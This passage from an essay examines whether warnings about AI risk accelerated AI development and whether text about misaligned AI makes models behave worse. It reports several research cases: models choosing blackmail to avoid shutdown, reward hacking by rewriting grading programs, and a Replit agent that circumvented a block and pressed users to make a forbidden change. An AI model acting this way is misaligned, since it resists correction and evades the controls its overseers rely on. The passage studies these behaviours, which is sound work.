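The founders' emails suggest that chips mattered more than laboratories. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks were "right all along" but needed modern hardware to work. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's company Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. Nvidia and its competitors were improving their chips for gamers and many other customers, so those improvements didn't depend on anyone's opinion of superintelligence.

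OpenAI was also too small at first to change the pace much by itself. In mid-2017 it had 600 graphics chips, while Sutskever estimated that one of Google's research groups had about 100,000. That June, a team of mostly Google researchers published the transformer, a neural-network design that they had tested on translation and that OpenAI later used in every GPT model.

### The chatbot boom without OpenAI

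OpenAI's largest contributions came later. It showed with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 that language models keep gaining abilities as they grow. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Timelines Wiki calls that success a likely trigger of the "arms race" in AI products that followed.

Google already had most of the technology when ChatGPT was released. It had announced LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about errors and offensive answers. Google announced a competitor only ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that OpenAI had added more commercial pressure than knowledge.

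Without OpenAI, another company would probably have applied that pressure before long. Two of LaMDA's creators had left Google, frustrated by its caution, and their start-up Character.AI opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Meta had released one that August. Neither was as successful as ChatGPT, but they make it hard to believe that the boom would have come ten years later without OpenAI. A delay of one or two years seems more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had encouraged several other companies to build models of that size, so the delay could have been longer if, without it, they had been slow to discover what larger models could do.

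To estimate the effect of the warnings, we also need the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without them. Suppose that chance is 70 per cent, and that OpenAI's absence would have delayed the boom by a year and a half. The expected effect is then 0.7 × 1.5, or about one year. Someone who thinks Altman would have started an AI company anyway might put the chance at 30 per cent, which makes the effect about five months. These numbers are guesses, but an effect of ten years would require much more extreme ones.

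Even insiders were bad at this kind of guess. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%", "Not 1%", without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. OpenAI got far more resources from Microsoft, and four years after his prediction Google was hurrying to catch up with it.

Delaying the boom by a year might not have delayed dangerous AI by a full year. Chips would have kept improving, so developers who started later could have made up some of the lost time. But the boom drew more money and researchers into AI, which has sped up work on both chips and models.

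OpenAI also helped its rivals more directly. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Karpathy warned that a laboratory too small to compete might be "making things worse" by publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents had warned Musk that OpenAI's openness might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, but he thought openness was good for recruitment in the meantime.

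Some safety research was also commercially useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about misalignment published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. This is one of the clearest cases of concern about AI leading to faster progress. But any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have needed a similar method, so the researchers may have brought it forward by only a few years.

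An additional laboratory doesn't always speed up the AI race, and OpenAI may have held some competitors back. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a small free model soon, partly to discourage others from releasing similar ones and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which emerged in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI didn't release such a model at the time.

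### Two essays and the race between governments

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on ways to control superintelligence, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. Like the letter to Roosevelt, it combined a warning with a call to hurry. Aschenbrenner warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, and he also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the government would end up running a project to build superintelligence.

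That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the main evidence of a connection is that it came five months later. The commission's job was to look for threats from China, and American officials had been treating AI as a contest with China for years. In October 2022, before ChatGPT, the US government had already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

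In an even earlier email, from July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman answered that OpenAI should first become a profit-making company and later a government project. A Chinese industrial policy prompted this exchange, rather than a warning that AI might escape control.

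Investors give better evidence. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after his essay, and by the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its investors presumably found the forecast persuasive. But a fund that buys existing shares in chip and power companies mostly pays other shareholders. It helps those companies only indirectly, by raising the price at which they can sell new shares, and the largest technology companies were already spending far more on data centres from their own profits.

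*AI 2027* was more plainly a warning. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build superintelligence, which then kills everyone. Vice President JD Vance said the next month that he had read it. When his interviewer asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

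*AI 2027* clearly reached Vice President Vance, but there is no good evidence that it made him want to develop AI faster. He took from the scenario a reason to worry about China, which could suggest that the warning fed a race. But in February, before *AI 2027* appeared, he had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer in May was, if anything, a little less hostile to caution.

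### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think that AI companies profit from warnings because a product sounds powerful, and so worth buying, if it might end the world. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into fears. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues accused the 2023 pause letter of spreading hype and distracting people from harms that AI was already causing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suspected that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get rules that would burden smaller competitors.

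An alarming statement about AI can be good publicity whatever its author intends. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI since before OpenAI existed, testified in court that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage" (ABC News). He was explaining a danger, but an investor could take it as a reason to buy shares. MyJoyOnline notes a similar suspicion about OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was hoping to sell shares on the stock market and so had an interest in talking up the power of its tools.

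Some of the founders' emails support a weaker version of the claim. While drafting OpenAI's launch announcement with Altman, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and said that to keep it the company should stay a non-profit if it could and put more effort into safety. He saw that a reputation for caution was useful for competing. But neither email shows anyone inventing a danger, and in the opening paragraphs they exchanged, Musk and Altman promised to benefit humanity and did not mention extinction.

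The timing also doesn't fit a pure sales pitch. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no product to sell. Musk and Altman both publicly called AI a threat to humanity before they had an AI company, and Musk was no less worried in private. However, someone can sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it.

At the trial, OpenAI opposed letting Musk's lawyers question an expert about extinction, and the judge limited what the expert could say. This is modest evidence that talk of extinction isn't simply good for business, because a company naturally behaves differently in front of a jury than in front of investors. Still, it shows that a warning can be used against the company that once gave it. According to PBS, OpenAI argued that Musk was using the whole lawsuit to help xAI.

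Warnings have also encouraged laws that the companies did not want. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, sponsored by campaigners against AI catastrophe, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against severe harm. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with Ng's idea that big companies want such rules, though they might prefer different rules they had helped to write.

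The effect on public trust is harder to measure. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Warnings of catastrophe may have contributed, but so may worries about jobs, cheating and fake pictures. We have no figures on how many customers or investors the warnings attracted, so we can't tell whether they helped or hurt the companies overall. The evidence does not support the claim that the warnings began as advertising.

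### Who built it, when, and how carefully

It is well established that the warnings influenced who built AI. People who had voiced fears of AI helped found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and there is good evidence that those fears were part of the reason in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the warnings, the leading American developers would probably have been Google and a few companies with no special interest in superintelligence. Meta and the main Chinese developers entered the field for other reasons.

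The best guess is that the warnings brought the commercial race forward by months or a couple of years, mostly through OpenAI. That guess could easily be wrong, because it depends on what Google and its former employees would have done with technology they already had. Altman exaggerated when he claimed that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate AGI. The people who built the chips, AlexNet and the transformer did more, even if OpenAI would not have existed without Yudkowsky.

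The hardest effect to judge is whether the warnings made developers more careful. Concern about catastrophe led companies to create safety teams and write rules for testing dangerous models. It also helped persuade Britain and the United States to set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and it probably contributed to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But some of the same concern had helped start the race between those companies. Without such competitors, Google might have thought less about losing control of a superintelligence, but it would probably have released its chatbots later.

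## Can written warnings about AI make AI systems behave worse?

Unlike earlier technologies, language models learn from what people write about them, so warnings about AI might change how AI systems behave even if the warnings persuade no one. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including predictions that AI will deceive people or rebel, and a model may learn from those predictions to act the same way. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

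Experiments show that training a model on a large amount of text about misbehaving AI can make it behave worse, especially if the text comes late in training. There is much less evidence that ordinary warnings do this to the systems people use, because further training often weakens the effect and sometimes reverses it.

### How a model could learn from a warning

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the problem in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. As he and later researchers describe it, the process has four steps:

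1. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text.
2. To predict well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters behave. If the AIs in the text usually scheme against people, it learns to expect scheming from an AI.
3. In post-training, developers teach the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant, so it now has to produce the words and actions of an AI.
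4. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, it may fall back on what it learned earlier about AIs.

Turner wanted companies to measure the effect and change their training if it proved strong. He didn't ask people to stop writing about the danger, and he doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of other words. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

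### Documents about cheating

An early test came from Anthropic in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which a model scores well on a task while ignoring what the user wanted. For example, a model that can't solve a programming problem might rewrite the grading program so that every answer passes.

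The researchers generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's family of models. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described it as never reward hacking, but neither contained examples of the behaviour. They trained copies of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat. The largest model in the main series cheated in 4.7 per cent of cases without the documents, 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and 3.5 per cent after training on the second. A separate model, Haiku, showed a similar pattern. Another model did not cheat more after training on the first set, and the researchers didn't know why.

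The worst behaviour, such as tampering with the grading program, was very rare to begin with, and realistic post-training removed nearly all of it. Some milder effects weakened but remained. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first used post-training to make reward-seeking very rare, then rewarded the models for cheating. Models trained on documents saying that Claude cheats began seeking rewards much more often than the others did. The documents may therefore have left a tendency that ordinary tests would miss.

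These documents were a much stronger dose than a typical warning. They described Claude by name, and the models read 92 million to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them in a single concentrated stage. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

### Models raised on different stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to answering this question by varying the text about AI that models were trained on from the start. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

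The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly everything about AI, along with passages about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the text when the researchers spread them throughout training.

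The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on sources such as *AI 2027* and wrote the synthetic documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect spread beyond the situations in the training text.

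The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after identical post-training. The "after" figures are for models given only instructions on how to answer.

| What the model read about AI | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
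| Extra bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Extra bad examples in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Extra bad examples in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Extra good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Extra good examples in the last 9% | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Extra good examples in the last 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The late bad examples provide the clearest evidence that training on text about misaligned AI can make a model behave worse. They raised the rate of misaligned answers well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even on the held-out questions, and part of the increase remained after post-training.

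Bad examples spread throughout training slightly raised the rate of misaligned answers on matched questions at first and had no effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, this is reassuring, because most real warnings are scattered through the web text used in pretraining. But developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, and that text might include a carefully written essay about AI risk.

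The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is harder to interpret. Filtering removed neutral and hopeful writing about AI as well as warnings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warnings. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to choose whichever answer came first. Since the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, that tendency pushes a score towards 50 per cent, which may explain part of the gap.

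One result fits Turner's hypothesis. After post-training, telling the model trained on ordinary text that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned answers on matched questions from 35 to 41 per cent, but hardly changed the filtered model's rate. However, the same instruction lowered the rate in three comparison models, Llama 2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Even without the instruction, OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers only 15 per cent of the time, close to the 13 per cent of the model trained on good examples throughout. The models differ in many ways, but this suggests that a model may not need specially chosen stories about AI in its training data to do well on the test.

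The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences may be due to chance. Short multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model would do on a long task. A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless extra training brought the bad behaviour back. The researchers withdrew that claim after a larger test and said they had read too much into their earlier results.

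The amount of text matters too. Even the late bad examples came to about 500 million tokens, or roughly 37,500 essays of 10,000 words each. In the last-1-per-cent case, they made up half of the training data at that stage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of one more essay.

### Did stories teach Claude to blackmail people?

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in invented situations where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the results Willison reproduces, models from five developers chose blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals.

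A year later the company said on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the company's evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude's post-training had consisted mostly of conversations, with little practice in acting on its own, so they think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction.

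In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. This suggests that post-training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from. The researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

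That is good evidence that text about AI can improve behaviour, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A different remedy worked at least as well on a group of similar tests. The researchers trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour fell from 22 to about 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also argue that training with rewards didn't cause the blackmail, because models kept improving during it. But Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the post, explains that these runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they don't show what happens when developers reward a model for finishing difficult work by any means. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the main cause was science fiction, which would exist without any serious warnings about AI.

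### Would it happen anyway?

Some researchers expect AI systems to deceive people and seek power whatever they read, because developers train them to achieve goals. An AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. Models from five companies all resorted to blackmail, but this doesn't show whether the cause was the text they read or their training to achieve goals, because the companies use similar text and similar training.

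AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that rewarding models for solving hard problems will teach them to pursue success and power. The group published *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in defending warnings. The piece gives the example of an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to talk users into making the change themselves. The agent could have behaved this way without having learned from stories about evil robots.

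The group also points out that post-training removed most of the effect in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. That is true of the worst behaviour, but the models that had read about cheating were still quicker to seek rewards when researchers later rewarded them for it. Reading about cheating may therefore add to the effect of rewards.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) provides more evidence for this. Models trained to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Adding one line to the instructions saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour. The researchers think the models had learned from pretraining text that cheating and other bad behaviour go together. But models could learn this from stories about dishonest people as easily as from warnings about AI.

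Suppose that training for goals would make AI systems seriously deceptive by 2032, and that warnings bring this forward to 2030. By Biggs's test, the warnings would have caused the deception before 2032 but not the deception after it. Those two years could still matter. In the discussion of Turner's post, the commenter Raemon said he hoped to use the first slightly superhuman systems to help make much stronger ones safe. He thought stories about misaligned AI might affect those early systems, but expected more capable ones to rediscover the strategies in the stories for themselves. Turner replied that he was concerned about whether the text makes an AI more inclined to deceive, not whether the AI knows that deception exists.

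### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to filter out text about misaligned AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and the model's average score on seven tests of general ability barely changed. The larger drawback is that models would understand less about AI risk. One of the researchers wrote in the comments on *Alignment Pretraining* that this loss would be large, and that they therefore didn't expect to recommend filtering. Such models would be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers.

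A developer might avoid this drawback by making the knowledge removable. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to confine knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. If this worked for writing about misaligned AI, safety researchers could use a version with the knowledge and the public could use one without it.

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering in the experiment, and didn't require the researchers to delete anything. Combining the two brought little further benefit after post-training. But the good examples lowered the average score on the ability tests from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. Documents about AIs making the right choice in dangerous situations did far better than general fiction about kind AIs, perhaps because the documents were closer to the test questions. Anthropic had more success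 with fiction, but it used more capable models and combined the stories with documents about Claude's values.

Training that closely resembles a test can also hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues found that practice on situations like the blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate without improving behaviour in a broader assessment. Tice and colleagues' held-out questions partly address this concern, but they had the same format as the other questions and covered similar dangers.

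A third approach is to keep the warnings in the training data but label documents about misaligned AI, then tell the finished model to continue only from documents without that label. This would preserve the knowledge, but someone would have to label a huge amount of text correctly. Tice and colleagues tried a related idea, inventing a new name for a virtuous AI and using it only in favourable stories. Telling the model that it was this character reduced misaligned answers compared with ordinary training, but less than the direct good examples did. One commenter on Turner's post worried that giving a model such a clearly defined good character might also make it easier for someone to bring out the opposite character.

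Website owners can also ask companies not to collect their pages for training, though companies may ignore the request. If companies comply, their models lose any useful knowledge the pages contain. Tice and colleagues' best remedy depended on such knowledge, because they used *AI 2027* and other writing about AI risk to decide which dangers their good examples should cover.

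## How should a warning be worded, and who should hear it?

A warning is much easier to judge afterwards if its author has stated what people could do to prevent the harm and what would show that the warning was wrong. Few warnings about AI include both. Choosing the audience is harder. A private warning avoids drawing public attention to a dangerous technology, but outsiders can't check it and officials can easily ignore it.

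### Projections and predictions

Climate scientists face this problem because their forecasts depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and people may emit less after hearing a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, therefore distinguishes predictions from projections. The IPCC's glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, defines a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually develop. A projection is the climate's simulated response to a scenario whose assumptions, such as those about emissions and technology, may not come true.

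Suppose scientists project 3 degrees of warming if emissions keep rising and 1.8 degrees if emissions halve. Emissions then halve, and the world warms by 1.9 degrees. The scientists were nearly correct, because their projection for halved emissions was 1.8 degrees. Someone who remembers only the higher figure will call them alarmists.

Zeke Hausfather and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's 1988 projection was too high partly because he assumed more methane and CFC emissions than occurred.

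This works because the same physics applies whether emissions rise or fall, so a correct projection for one scenario is evidence for the others. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such theory behind them, so if people take the precaution, we learn little from the outcome about whether the forecast of what would happen without it was right.

### A condition can excuse anything

A forecaster who warns of disaster "if nothing is done" can always find a precaution to credit when the disaster doesn't come, because somebody always does something about a danger. If a predicted AI disaster hasn't happened by 2030, the forecaster could point to a new law, a two-week pause in training or the public concern that the forecast itself aroused.

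The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. Its condition is clearer than most because it is a single act: building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. But nothing can refute the forecast until someone builds one, and if the forecast is right, nobody will survive to confirm it.

Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations, an employee complained that people mistake its arguments for predictions. MIRI had argued that an AI could escape even if its developers cut it off from the internet and let only a few trusted people talk to it. Developers instead connected their systems to the internet, and some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong. The employee was right to object, because MIRI could argue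 that an AI would escape strict precautions without predicting that developers would take them.

Another commenter replied that the employee was defending the modest claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while the book makes the much stronger claim that it would kill everyone. The employee saw no conflict between the two claims. But a forecaster who can switch between a strong claim and a weak one is as hard to refute as one who attaches a convenient condition to a forecast.

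The employee also repeated a comparison Yudkowsky has used, that it is hard to predict a strong chess program's moves but easy to predict that it will win. The same may be true of superintelligence, but we trust the prediction about chess because strong programs have already won many games. Superintelligence has no such record, so we need some predictions about its moves. The employee did offer a few, saying that MIRI had long expected AI systems to deceive people and to exploit badly chosen goals, and that AI systems now do both.

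### What to state in advance

Three additions make it harder to excuse a failed forecast:

1. Name the precaution, who would have to take it and by when. The forecaster should also say whether half of it would count.
2. Name early signs that should appear well before the disaster. The best ones don't depend on whether people take the precaution. Tests of an AI system before its developer adds safeguards are a good example, since they resemble tests of unrepaired computers before 2000.
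3. Name the result that would count against the warning, both if people act and if they don't.

Take the vague warning "Unless we act soon, AI will escape our control." It doesn't say who should act, what they should do or what counts as escape. Here is a more precise version, with invented figures:

- **Precaution:** By the end of 2027, the United States and China each require outside inspectors to test the most capable AI agents, and ban the release of any that repeatedly exceed their authorised limits. A voluntary accord does not count.
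- **Forecast:** Without these laws, there is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least 100 deaths. With them in both countries, the chance is 10 per cent. With a law in only one, it is 25 per cent.
- **Early sign:** There is an 80 per cent chance that in a fixed set of tests, without added safeguards, the most capable agents of 2028 will exceed their limits more often than those of 2026.
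- **Evidence against:** The rate in those tests stays level or falls, or 2030 ends without such a disaster and without the laws.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of the disaster at 2 per cent without the laws and 1 per cent with them, and the chance of the early sign at 30 per cent. A reader initially thinks the sceptic and the forecaster are equally likely to be right. If neither law passes and no disaster occurs, her confidence in the forecaster should fall to 42 per cent. If both laws pass and no disaster occurs, it should fall only to 48 per cent. If the early sign fails to appear, that alone should lower her confidence to 22 per cent. She would learn this two years before the deadline, whether or not anyone had heeded the warning.

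The forecaster also has to record all this where nobody can quietly alter it. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public register in which each forecast has a date, a probability, its conditions and the evidence behind it. The register's operators would close forecasts once events had settled them and revise others as conditions changed. Nobody has yet shown that such a register would work on this scale, and the revisions could again give forecasters room for excuses unless readers can still see the original wording.

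Forecasters who give separate figures for action and inaction also don't need to find one figure that stays accurate after people react. But readers may still forget that the inaction figure assumes nobody acts, as many did with Imperial College's projection of 510,000 deaths. Putting both figures in the same sentence helps, because nobody can then quote the frightening one without cutting the sentence.

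### Information hazards

Even a precise and accurate warning can do harm if the wrong people hear it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so an unfounded rumour that starts a race is dangerous but isn't an information hazard.

Several of his categories apply to warnings about AI. A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable reader can work out the details. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

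An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an attacker still has to work out which of the many ways to do harm are worth trying. If experts hold repeated conferences about defending against viruses, they suggest to the attacker that viruses are more promising than explosives. Bostrom therefore rejects the excuse that discussing a published idea can do no further harm.

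Keeping quiet can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may convince a rival that it is valuable, as happened when Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Bostrom also describes a signalling hazard, in which serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, leaving an important danger unstudied.

Bostrom set out to list these hazards, not to weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. For AI, the balance depends partly on how many capable people still haven't taken its potential seriously. In 2010 a talk about superintelligence could introduce an investor to an idea he would otherwise have ignored. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so they could learn little about its promise from another general warning. But someone who wants a weapon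 could still learn something new from a warning that describes a particular way to build one.

### MIRI's turn from closed research to public campaigning

MIRI has tried both secrecy and publicity. Its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its research results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) contrasted this with AI researchers' usual practice of posting their papers publicly online.

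MIRI feared that research meant to make AI safe might also show people how to make it more powerful, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't speed the calculation up. Probability theory alone isn't enough to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI didn't know which of these its own ideas would resemble, so it preferred to wait before sharing them, possibly for a very long time.

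MIRI had more ordinary reasons for secrecy too. Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, because they no longer shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish. MIRI also thought its unfinished work was of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. It admitted that secrecy would make it harder to collaborate with other researchers.

The policy covered research results rather than warnings. MIRI had put outreach aside because many other people were already doing it, so its later campaign was more a change of priorities than a decision that secrecy had been wrong.

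By the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at zero, according to *TIME* (2023). In February 2023 he appeared on a cryptocurrency podcast, expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and was surprised that people listened. In March he published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

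At the start of 2024 MIRI made policy and communication a higher priority than research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

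One employee, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote to that announcement. She thought MIRI should keep doing substantial research and make technical arguments to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, rather than philosophical arguments to the public.

In May 2024 MIRI explained why it would speak bluntly. It thought many groups that privately agreed with it already offered diluted warnings, that audiences recognise political manipulation, and that only the full message could persuade governments to take the drastic action it wanted. It accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings. DT Next reports that bluntness has led some people to call Yudkowsky an extremist or a crank.

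Bluntness might be the right choice, but MIRI had little evidence that it was. It admitted that it could hardly measure which articles, podcasts or interviews worked. A commenter on the 2024 announcement worried that if MIRI insisted that controlling AI is extremely hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop believing its other warnings. Another commenter rightly replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong about this.

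### Does MIRI regret its earlier outreach?

MIRI has admitted one large mistake from its early years, which was hurrying to build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and he later decided this was completely wrong. The admission concerns MIRI's early enthusiasm for AI rather than its warnings.

Yudkowsky has also written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He blames the people who launched it and doesn't say he should have kept his fears from them.

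More recently, MIRI has regretted staying silent. In its *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to state their real beliefs "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a concern and take it less seriously.

Others have been more willing to question the outreach. henryaj asks in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* whether being right led effective altruists to help build what they wanted to control. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a longstanding critic reopened an argument about MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a safe, world-changing AI itself. A commenter on the post doubted that this plan had sped up the race, because Hassabis probably didn't found DeepMind out of fear that MIRI would succeed.

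The commenter separated the plan from Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which MIRI could have avoided while keeping the plan. One of those talks, in 2000, reportedly introduced Legg to AGI, but it can't have been a warning because Yudkowsky didn't yet think AI was dangerous. The introduction to Thiel came later. If outreach did harm, it probably did so by bringing ambitious people and investors together, which a warning to legislators need not do.

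### Private warnings and public ones

A private warning is most justified when it contains details that an attacker could use. An official can also act on a private warning without embarrassment or panic. But outsiders can't judge the evidence, and the recipient loses little by ignoring the warning. For example, Anderson's boss warned a bank in 1986 about storing years as two digits, and had no recourse except to resign.

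When a warning is public, critics can look for mistakes in it and voters can press officials to respond. MIRI wants to reach the public for this reason, and it values technical audiences partly because they can put its arguments "on trial". But investors, rival governments and criminals can read a public warning too.

Computer security researchers who find a flaw often compromise by telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The maker has time to write a fix, and the deadline discourages it from doing nothing. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to software companies was a similar compromise.

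Keeping a warning private for 90 days works less well when the fear is losing control of a superintelligence, because nobody has a repair to write in that time. There is also less reason for secrecy, since general arguments about that danger usually contain little that an attacker could use. A sensible rule is to publish the claim, its probability and the proposed precaution, and to give dangerous details only to people who can repair the fault and to an independent checker. The checker matters most when the warning comes from a company whose rivals may suspect a bluff. According to MIRI's account of its communications in 2024, it kept some of its work confidential even after choosing a public campaign.

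### The objection that catastrophe is the wrong subject

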